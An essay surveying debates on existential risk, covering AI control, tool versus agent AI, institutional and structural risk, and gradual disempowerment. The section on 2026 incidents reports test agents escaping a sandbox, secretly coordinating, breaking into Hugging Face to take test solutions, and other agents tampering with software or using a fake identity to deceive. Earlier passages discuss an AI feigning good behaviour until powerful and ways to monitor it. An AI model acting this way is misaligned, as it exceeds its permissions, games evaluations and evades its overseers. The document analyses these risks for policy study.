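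People who see AI as a controllable tool favor safeguards that engineers already use elsewhere. Under the security rule called least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires, just as a hotel guest's key opens one room. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, and stock markets adopted more of them after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Designers can also make an AI's actions reversible, monitor it while it runs, and have simpler, more reliable systems watch the more capable ones.

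Training can't prevent all harm because a model often lacks the context that makes an action harmful. A model drafting a persuasive email has no information about whether the request came from a marketing department or a fraudster. An email filter can check incoming messages for suspicious patterns, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor want most protections placed at this later stage, where they would also help against an AI with the wrong aims.

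Narayanan and Kapoor regard a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong aims as the most speculative risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could show this. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the AI scenario because organisations extend trust in stages. If a robot sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

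Extending trust to AIs in stages screens out those that take orders too literally, but it might miss one that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Soares worries about this case. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can inspect an AI's internals and use other AIs to detect deception. In effect, they expect operators to notice a large share of failed attempts, whereas Soares expects a superintelligence to make almost no failed attempts that anyone could notice. The hundred-routes calculation shows how much the outcome depends on that share.

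In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They argued that even an AI that improved itself would face external limits that a better design couldn't remove. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens says that some of their policy conclusions may be correct, but that it is "deeply wrong" to view AI as a tool that can be controlled without a breakthrough.

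Narayanan was more guarded in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk he gave at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July. He said that the framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He also said that the accuracy of leading models had risen sharply over roughly two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. For now, he said, an agent can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, or run without a person, but it can't do all three at once. He thought that a world in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would already be a catastrophe for democracy and human dignity, even if every AI was aligned.

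Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to reward companies that keep their AI under control. Their main example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and headed for closure. They concede that this did not happen with social media, because it is hard to trace a social harm to one company's product. They also leave out military AI, saying it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. That is a large omission for anyone worried about extinction, since armed forces hold the most destructive weapons and may have the strongest reasons to let machines make fast decisions.

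### Drexler's services

Seven years earlier, Drexler, who had warned of self-copying machines in the 1980s, reached a similar conclusion by looking at how engineers build AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he accepted that AI would become superintelligent but doubted that it would arrive as a single mind with its own plans. He expanded the argument in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

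Drexler thought people had imagined advanced AI as an agent because the only intelligent systems they knew were agents like themselves. The AI systems that engineers actually build perform services, each of which does something a person supposedly wants, in limited time and with limited resources. AI can also take over the tasks involved in building AI one by one, so progress would speed up without any one system working to make itself more powerful. Drexler called the end point "comprehensive AI services", which would be as general as any single mind because one of the services would be to develop new services. In this picture, intelligence is a resource people use, like electricity, and agents are some of the products they make with it.

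Drexler's best example is a translation program. To translate a chemistry textbook or a novel well, it would need to know a great deal about chemistry, history and human motives, and it might know more than any person. But it only turns one string of characters into another, and Drexler saw no reason to call it an agent. He also distinguished learning from competence, noting that we call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. A developer can train a system and then use it with the learning switched off.

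Drexler thought AI services could be dangerous. He warned of "nasty scenarios" if a system learned by trial and error, had free access to the internet and was told to make as much money as possible. But he worried more about the people who would use AI. In his military example, an AI proposes several strategies that would kill different numbers of civilians, and commanders choose one. The commanders keep control because they don't want to give up their power, so other people's safety depends on what the commanders want.

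The translator shows that a system could be superintelligent without being an agent, but not that people will be satisfied with such systems. Drexler also doubted in 2018 that anybody could sensibly train one system to learn about everything from organic chemistry to ancient Greek, because he couldn't see what single reward it would learn from. Language models have weakened that argument. Developers start by training them to predict text, and predicting text about chemistry and Greek well requires some grasp of both. But companies sell these general systems much as he expected, as services that work on a customer's task and then stop.

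### The pull towards agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had made a simpler proposal in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky's "tool AI" would likewise calculate which action best served an aim, show the user that action and the alternatives, and let the user decide. He thought MIRI had neglected this option.

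The freedom to reject a tool's advice protects users less as the advice gets further beyond what they understand. A driver can compare a navigation app's suggested route with the road ahead, but someone who asks for a cure and receives instructions for making an unfamiliar molecule may have no idea what else the molecule does.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen raised a different difficulty in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Suppose one trading firm's program recommends trades and waits for approval, while its rival's program makes them itself. The rival will be faster and cheaper, so the cautious firm will either copy it or lose business. Gwern also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem, while a passive system has to work with what it is given.

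The market has largely moved as Gwern predicted. Programmers quickly adopted coding agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says every organisation that gives agents passwords and network access is like the owner of a small chemical plant. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of the argument, saying that safer systems in which a person approves each step may lose out to less safe ones.

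The best evidence that people can keep AI under control is Narayanan's observation that agents that work alongside a person have done better than those meant to replace one. Companies that rushed to automate their business processes ran into unexpected costs and even legal liability. That gives them a commercial reason to keep people involved while agents are unreliable, but they would have a reason to remove those people if agents became reliable enough to seem safe unsupervised.

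### Keeping the tools and giving up some agents

Competition doesn't have to decide the matter if governments limit it or scientists offer something better. Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy (acting with little oversight), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). AlphaFold is extremely competent but does one thing. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. A chatbot can discuss almost anything but mostly waits for someone to ask.

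Aguirre thinks people can govern systems like these as they govern other powerful technologies. In his view, a system with all three properties at or above the level of top human experts would be "inherently uncontrollable", because nobody could understand or predict it. He wants governments to prevent anyone from building such a system, and developers to build powerful tools instead. These tools can include agents if they are narrow and controllable.

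Under Narayanan's rule about agents, too, only two of three properties can go together, but he regards this as a limit of present technology. Aguirre expects companies to overcome that limit soon and wants a legal one to replace it. The legal limit may be hard to enforce because users can add autonomy themselves. Aguirre describes how developers connect a model to other software so that it can search the web, run programs and check its own work. With enough such additions, a customer could turn a model sold as a tool into a fairly autonomous agent.

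Bengio, one of the most prominent signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction, proposed a technical alternative with his colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities rather than certainties. Its developers wouldn't train it to please people or achieve results in the world, because Bengio and his colleagues think such training can give a system dangerous goals.

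Scientists could use the system for research, and developers could use it to guard an ordinary agent. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the chance was too high. This answers part of Gwern's objection, since a company could keep its agent and add the guard. But the guard would have to understand the agent's plans, and each check would take time and cost money.

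A Scientist AI could also become part of an agent if somebody kept asking it what to do next and had a program carry out the answers. Even without that, a doomsday cult could use it to learn how to make a virus unless the AI's operators restricted its answers. Bengio's proposal, like Aguirre's, mainly addresses the danger that an AI will pursue aims of its own. It does much less to address Nielsen's worry about what people will do with deep knowledge.

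### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could attack computer systems. According to MINT Research (2026), the test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Agents running on these models left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found and contained an AI agent in its systems, but it didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

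Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of the agents' attempts failed, but they gained administrator access to internal systems and reached some source code. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently related to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

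*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had secretly communicated with one another through message boards. One wrote "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?" before it left the test environment. The agents broke into another company to get a test result and took solutions to the test from a Hugging Face database, according to OpenAI's account, which Recorded Future also summarises.

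The software engineer Martin Fowler (2026) reports in *Fragments* that Anthropic then checked its own models and found three incidents in which they had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data. He quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who concluded that testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks is "a spectacularly risky business". Two more incidents came to light later: one in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, and one in June, a breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* cites both as examples of the risk that such incidents go unreported.

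Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute give a rough idea of how often agents take unsanctioned actions. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports that the institute did 122 runs with seven models and recorded 19 such actions in ten of the runs, or about 8% of them. The actions included an attempt to tamper with software that other people rely on and the use of a fake identity to deceive someone. At that rate, 30 such runs would have a 92% chance of including at least one with an unsanctioned action. But Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the model.

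Some people read these events as a sign that control is failing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists the Hugging Face breach as its first indication of a loss of control. The institute's 2025 exercises, which simulated such a loss at an AI company, showed monitoring lagging well behind what the models could do. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the attack was bound to happen. Fowler compared the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory and blamed the companies for insufficient controls. In a later *Fragments* post, Fowler noted, as the journalist Ezra Klein had to Toner, that none of the agents asked a human whether they were allowed to coordinate.

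Others see mistakes that ordinary engineering can correct. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), the computer scientist Daniel Alabi says that OpenAI judged the model's intent once, at the start of a long test, and should have judged it again whenever the agents gained a new ability or tool. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport argues that the supposed society of agents was many separate copies of a program running on the same servers, probably to save time. He adds that OpenAI had reportedly tuned the model to cooperate, which would make the messages less surprising. The Foundation for American Innovation treats the episode as the kind of accident that complex organisations should expect.

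None of Narayanan and Kapoor's main essays, as listed in *At a glance* in early September, dealt with the July incidents, but much of what happened fits their account. Least privilege and live monitoring are old ideas, and better use of them could have stopped the agents or exposed them sooner. The victim's own defences, where Narayanan and Kapoor said protection should be, also caught the intruder. No one has reported that the agents tried to take over anything unrelated to the test. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that they never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could still switch them off.

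Narayanan and Kapoor expected risks to arise mainly when people deploy AI, after it has earned trust in less important work. The attack on Hugging Face does not fit this account well, because the harm came from testing that is meant to happen before a model is trusted. One of the models involved was unreleased, and nobody had decided to trust it with anything. The attack also shows that noticing failures late helps little. Most of the agents' thousands of attempts failed, and any of those failures could have led OpenAI to stop the test, but the agents had reached production systems by the time anyone outside caught them.

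The incidents therefore support the claim that engineers can control today's agents without a scientific breakthrough, but undermine the expectation that companies will apply what engineers already know without outside pressure. They provide little evidence about controlling a system that could recognise which of its actions its operators were watching. Cutting off internet access, as OpenAI did before it resumed training, is simple and probably effective for a model in training. But customers buy agents largely to work online, so a company can't protect outsiders from those agents by disconnecting them.

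## The case that the danger lies in institutions

OpenAI could have contained the agents that broke into Hugging Face by using methods its engineers already knew. People who think the danger lies in institutions see the same pattern in many disasters, where a protection existed but whoever was in charge hadn't paid for it, had switched it off, or had some reason to prefer the risk. Institutions here include governments, armies, companies and laboratories, and the laws and markets they operate under. On this view, a virus or a missile causes a catastrophe only if it reaches people who can't withstand it, and institutions largely determine whether that happens.

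### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Researchers who study earthquakes and floods distinguish the event itself from the weaknesses of the place it strikes. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, applied the same scheme to human extinction:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake threatens people only if they live in an earthquake zone and their buildings would collapse.

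In the invented case of the group that engineers a virus, the virus is the hazard. Suppose 60% of the world's eight billion people are exposed to it and half of them die, for a total of 2.4 billion deaths. If governments instead close airports early, so that only 20% are exposed, and stockpiled masks and drugs cut deaths to one in ten, the same virus kills 160 million people. That would still be one of the worst events in history, but better preparation would have saved more than two billion lives.

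Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise, which helps show which ones the law could change. Governments can't change people's need to breathe, but they can correct an omission, such as having no factory ready to make vaccines, or negligence, as when years of dishonesty have left the public unwilling to follow health advice. Some vulnerabilities are deliberate. For example, an intelligence agency that finds a flaw in power station software may keep it secret, hoping to use it against a rival. People sometimes choose exposure too. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans, knowing that the city would remain unsafe.

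The scheme supports the institutions view less than it seems to. If nobody had made the virus, nobody would have died from it, so removing the hazard works at least as well as improving the defences. The deaths can't be divided among the factors, just as a field's area can't be divided between its length and its width. The categories also overlap. Liu and colleagues list people who want to kill everyone as a vulnerability, though such people could as easily be listed as a hazard. They also accept that some hazards, such as a physics experiment that made our part of space uninhabitable, are so large that the other two factors hardly matter. Mirror bacteria might be close to that large a hazard.

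The scheme is more useful for finding dangers that a list of hazards would miss. Much of the world depends on the same few staple crops and computer chip designs, so a single crop disease or security flaw could do damage almost everywhere. A society with enough such weaknesses might collapse after a shock that a sturdier one would survive. Liu and colleagues call these slow, undramatic endings "boring apocalypses".

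Cremer and Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the field's own methods led it to neglect social causes like these. They said the study of existential risk was dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that defined the risk as the loss of an enormously valuable future. They thought this definition depended on ethical views that most people don't share, and that the approach suited the interests of elites who were themselves adding to the danger. They wanted researchers to study how people might go extinct separately from how bad extinction would be, and to borrow newer methods from the wider study of risk. The separation would help because someone who cares nothing about the distant future can still want to know what might kill everyone alive today. But even if the field neglects social causes, they may not be the most important ones, and showing that they are would take evidence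 from real cases.

### Normal accidents and the false alarm of 1983

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

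In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, make such accidents unavoidable in the long run. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that each step quickly triggers the next, with little slack in which to stop. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system is built, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. He thought that people should give up both nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

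Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new satellites. Ground radar detected no missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missile launches.

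The error is a good example of interactive complexity, because the sun, clouds and satellites happened to line up in a way the designers hadn't allowed for. The system was also tightly coupled, since a missile takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to Russia, which would have left Soviet leaders only minutes to decide. But it had some slack, because the warning went to a person who could doubt it and the radar provided an independent check. If the satellites had been able to launch missiles automatically, the same error could have started a war.

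The incident is weaker evidence for Perrow than it first appears, because a war would have confirmed his theory, but its supporters can also explain the absence of one by pointing to the slack. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan's study of American nuclear forces, covers a longer record. It describes many close calls that fitted Perrow's theory, though none led to an accidental nuclear war. It is also unclear how near the world came to war in 1983, because Petrov's superiors might have doubted the warning too.

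Governments chose much of the danger from nuclear weapons. Liu and colleagues classify "launch on warning", the policy of firing before enemy missiles land, as a deliberate vulnerability, because it makes retaliation more certain but raises the risk of accidental war. They cite the economist Kenneth Boulding, who observed that nuclear weapons would deter nobody if they had no chance of going off. A country could keep all its warheads and still reduce the risk by giving up launch on warning. The technology view does not easily explain how the same weapons could become safer overnight, although they would be just as destructive if used.

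### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It then expanded its secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian drug research centres. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the programme prepared smallpox for use as a weapon.

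The smallpox work is especially striking because the Soviet Union had proposed the worldwide campaign to eradicate the disease and donated huge amounts of vaccine. Once the campaign succeeded, countries stopped vaccinating and a new generation grew up without immunity, so the Soviet government was preparing to bring back a disease to which people had become more vulnerable.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government in Moscow didn't admit the military's responsibility until 1992. According to Alibek, workers had removed a clogged filter, and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. A missing filter can be explained without a theory of complex systems. The more important question is why a city had a factory for anthrax weapons.

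Knowledge of biology doesn't explain why the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons, because the United States had similar knowledge and ended its own offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet decision didn't require anyone to want a catastrophe. The Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspections, and Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme, recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too. If each side expects the other to cheat and neither can check, a treaty may do little more than persuade both to hide their work.

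The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that an institution can create a hazard as well as leave people exposed to one. It is less useful as evidence about extinction, because neither anthrax nor smallpox was likely to kill everyone. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, and smallpox killed roughly three in ten of those it infected. A similar programme using today's biology might produce something worse, and that danger would depend on both the government's funding and the biology that made the pathogens possible.

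### Structural risk

A cautious government can do something dangerous because it believes a rival is cheating. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called dangers of this kind structural. They thought discussions of AI focused too much on accidents, in which a system does something unintended, and misuse, in which a person does harm on purpose. Both categories direct attention to the person or system that acted last. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

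Their historical example is the First World War. European armies had to move by rail, and the timetables fitted together so closely that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, this turned a crisis in which most governments were acting defensively into a general war, so railways that ran as planned helped to cause millions of deaths. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

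AI might make hidden submarines and missiles easier to track, and so create the incentive to strike first that Bostrom described, even if the missiles themselves contained no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who said that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its enemies did and gained a speed advantage from them. An opponent that followed the same rule might want to avoid such weapons but still build them because it misread what the Americans were doing.

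Incentives can also cause what looks like a technical failure. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to stop, but that engineers had disabled its emergency brake. Commentators had first blamed the vision system. The engineers feared that too much sudden braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

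Better engineers might well have made the same choice under the same pressure, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe look beyond the individual. But the engineers and their managers still chose, and other people might have refused. In the forum discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that "structural" suggests nobody in particular was at fault. Another participant thought that much of the existential risk from AI might come from negligence, which falls between accident and misuse. If so, punishing negligent companies would itself change the structure by making it unprofitable to cut corners.

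### Decisive and accumulative risk

Structural pressures can build up for years, whereas most stories about AI and extinction end with a single event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the familiar story that a superintelligence abruptly kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

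Kasirzadeh illustrates the alternative with a story set in 2040. By then AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake videos have made it almost impossible for people to agree on basic facts. Governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents, followed by a financial crash and riots. People no longer believe official announcements, so governments can't restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have treated the same blackout as an emergency and repaired the grid.

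The obvious objection is that civilisations have often collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread to all the others, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. That explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 is an awkward example for her, since trade and travel recovered within a few years. For a collapse to be existential, something would have to stop the survivors from rebuilding, and her account doesn't include such an obstacle.

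Her hypothesis is more convincing as an account of how ordinary harms could make an existential hazard harder to survive. If fake videos destroyed public trust in health authorities, an engineered virus released a year later would kill more people. The videos couldn't threaten humanity by themselves, but they would increase what Liu and colleagues call vulnerability.

### Gradual disempowerment

A slow catastrophe might not involve a collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a world in which companies and governments keep working, perhaps better than ever, but stop serving people because they no longer need them. People visibly influence institutions through elections and consumer choice, but the paper suggests that being needed may matter more. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers have received around 60% of its income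 for over a century. Even a dictator needs tax revenue and soldiers who will follow orders.

They describe how this could change in the economy, the state and culture. Put together, the steps are roughly these:

1. AI learns to do most work better or more cheaply than people. Companies that insist on human workers and managers lose business to companies that don't, so even reluctant owners hand over tasks and later decisions.
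2. Wages shrink as a share of income. People have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.
3. Governments get more of their revenue from AI and less from workers. They have less to lose by neglecting schools or ignoring voters.
4. AI takes over much of the work of officials, police and soldiers. Rulers no longer need people who might refuse an order, and they can detect a protest before it grows.
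5. AI also produces much of what people read and watch, and many people turn to it for friendship and advice. An ideology that harmed its followers used to die out if it ruined too many of them. If AI systems can keep it going, that limit disappears.
6. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Companies use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which then allow them to replace more people.
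7. People eventually lose the ability to control resources or influence events. They might live comfortably while deciding nothing important, or AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford food.

None of these steps requires an AI to rebel. Every system could do exactly what its operator asked, and each operator could be responding sensibly to competition. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual AI systems wouldn't be enough. They also doubt that people can simply use one institution to repair another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would rely for that income on a state that no longer needed them.

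Oil-rich countries provide some evidence for the third step. Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for countries that live largely on income such as oil revenue, and whose rulers can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. It also kept taxing and employing its citizens, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

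A more serious difficulty is that people may resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing developments that reinforce the danger and omitting those that would check it. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may organise, vote or riot long before the machines arrive. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, whether or not the AI ever appears.

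Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to lose power without resisting. Resistance would have the best chance of working early on, while companies still needed workers and governments still needed soldiers. But conflict could also make matters worse. A government might automate its police sooner if it feared unrest, or its army if it feared a foreign rival.

The argument depends heavily on its first step, so it is less independent of the intelligence view than it looks. Making people unnecessary across the whole economy would take AI with broad abilities, not a specialized system like AlphaFold. If such AI spread as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people would have longer to respond. The last step is also the least certain. Kulveit and colleagues say the process could plausibly end in extinction, but for that to happen, owners and voters would have to keep losing control of resources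 even once their survival was at stake. Even if everyone had plenty to eat, a permanent loss of control would still be existential by Bostrom's definition.

This kind of loss is difficult to regulate because no single system causes it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that much of the prevention would have to happen after AI was in use, by managing how it enters the economy and making sure people could still meet their basic needs. Companies now look for dangerous capabilities by testing a model before release, but such tests would reveal little about whether its customers were going to replace their staff.

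### Companies and states as superhuman optimisers

Some people think humanity already lives with powerful optimisers that don't share its goals. In 2017 the novelist Charles Stross described corporations as very old and very slow forms of AI. A large company can design and build an airliner, which no individual could do, and it may pursue profit long after its founders have died. That aim can conflict with the public good. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence governments and public attitudes.

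Competition can make this worse. Liu and colleagues use "Moloch", the name of a god associated with child sacrifice, for processes that begin with a legitimate goal but lead to increasingly perverse ways of reaching it. A fishing company may know that its industry is destroying the fish stocks, but if it catches less, its competitors will catch more, so the companies together produce a result that none of them wanted.

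People draw opposite conclusions from comparing companies to superintelligent AI. Some conclude that the feared takeover has already happened, so campaigners should worry about corporations first. Others are reassured, because humanity has survived companies and states for centuries and can presumably survive AI. Both groups assume that a company is superhuman in the same way a superintelligence would be.

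The usual reply is that companies consist of human minds working at human speed. Adding people helps with work they can divide, such as building an airliner, but much less with a problem that needs a single insight. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. They gave him one of the hardest games of his career, but he won. A company that employed 50,000 ordinary chess players would probably do no better against the chess program Stockfish.

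Speed also affects control. A regulator can keep up with a company whose board meets once a month, because people at both think at the same pace. A company's employees can refuse to cooperate or tell outsiders what it is doing. Western governments learned much of what they knew about Biopreparat from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, who defected in 1989. No company could profit from killing everyone, because it would lose its workers, customers and shareholders.

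These are good reasons to think that companies and states are less dangerous than a superintelligence with the wrong goals. But each depends on the institution needing people. If AI took over the work of a company's engineers, managers and lawyers, the company would make decisions faster and have fewer employees who might object. Its owners could still stop it if they understood what it was doing and were willing to give up the profit. Today's companies are therefore a poor comparison for AI, but they would become a better one as they automated.

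### Why extinction became possible only recently

A medieval king could be as cruel or incompetent as any modern ruler, but he had no means of ending humanity. That is hard to explain if bad institutions are the source of existential risk, because the obvious change since then is in technology.

One reply is that institutions have changed too. People in the Americas never knew that the western Roman Empire had fallen. Liu and colleagues argue that separate civilisations have now merged into one, so there may be no outsiders left to carry on after a collapse. This merging explains why a collapse might now reach everyone, but most people could survive a collapse, and merging can't explain the appearance of weapons that kill millions of people.

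A better reply is that institutions helped to produce the new technologies. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička adds that those who want to go through may pay others to open it. The American government did this when it funded the atomic bomb, as the Soviet government did with Biopreparat. Funders can also try to prevent a technology from being developed, as those who refuse to pay for mirror life are doing.

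The objection still shows that institutions can't be the whole explanation. Technology explains why the danger is greater now than in the Middle Ages, while institutions explain why countries with similar technology can face or create very different dangers. The comparison between countries may be more useful for deciding what to do today, because governments can choose which weapons to fund but can't return to medieval science.

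Even excellent institutions would leave some danger. The scientists who underestimated the Castle Bravo explosion did so by mistake, not because they were cheating on a treaty or cutting costs to beat a competitor. An honest, well-funded laboratory could make a worse mistake. Good institutions could require more checking before a risky experiment, but they couldn't guarantee that anyone would think of the right thing to check.

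## Whether greater intelligence brings decisive power

The first disagreement is over whether a mind that thinks far better than people could therefore overpower them. The scientists who underestimated the Castle Bravo explosion were highly capable, but they discovered their mistake only by setting off the bomb. Would a much better mind have needed the test? Those who believe such a mind could overpower people could argue that people gained their control over other species, and all their weapons and wealth, by thinking, so a better thinker would find or build whatever it lacked. It might start with only an internet connection and still gain the means to change the physical world quickly, in ways nobody had foreseen.

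Critics reply that getting something done takes more than thinking. Finding out whether a drug works requires testing it, and winning a war requires soldiers who follow orders.

### Cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals

In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding argues that people use "intelligence" to mean both cognitive ability, such as reasoning and calculation, and the ability to achieve goals, which also depends on tools, energy and other people. If everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more electricity. They could design better machines, but many machines already reach 15 to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, and one at 25% could double its efficiency only twice.

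Legg and Hutter, like many people who fear superintelligence, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, a system vastly more intelligent than all of humanity would get its way against humanity. But AI developers mostly measure and improve cognitive ability. Anyone who argues from excellent test scores to the defeat of humanity has therefore changed the meaning of "intelligence", unless they explain how cognitive ability would enable the system to achieve its goals against human opposition.

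Vinding's distinction doesn't show that decisive power is hard to gain. Limits on efficiency matter a great deal to someone who wants a larger economy, but an AI that wanted power could try to take over existing factories and power stations instead of building better ones. Vinding finds such a takeover extremely difficult to imagine, because so many people work together to keep them running.

### Knowledge needs experiments

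Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to become extremely powerful but has also written about what would hold it back. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks what more intelligence is worth when something else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. His list of what might run out, or get in the way, has five entries:

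- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
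- **People.** Laws, clinical trials and old habits slow down changes that would work technically.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei had in mind a well-behaved AI that wouldn't break laws or harm people to get results. A hostile AI might skip clinical trials, so the legal delays that frustrate drug companies would offer little protection against it. It would still have to wait for cells to grow, and people would try to stop it, which might be a bigger obstacle than the legal delays.

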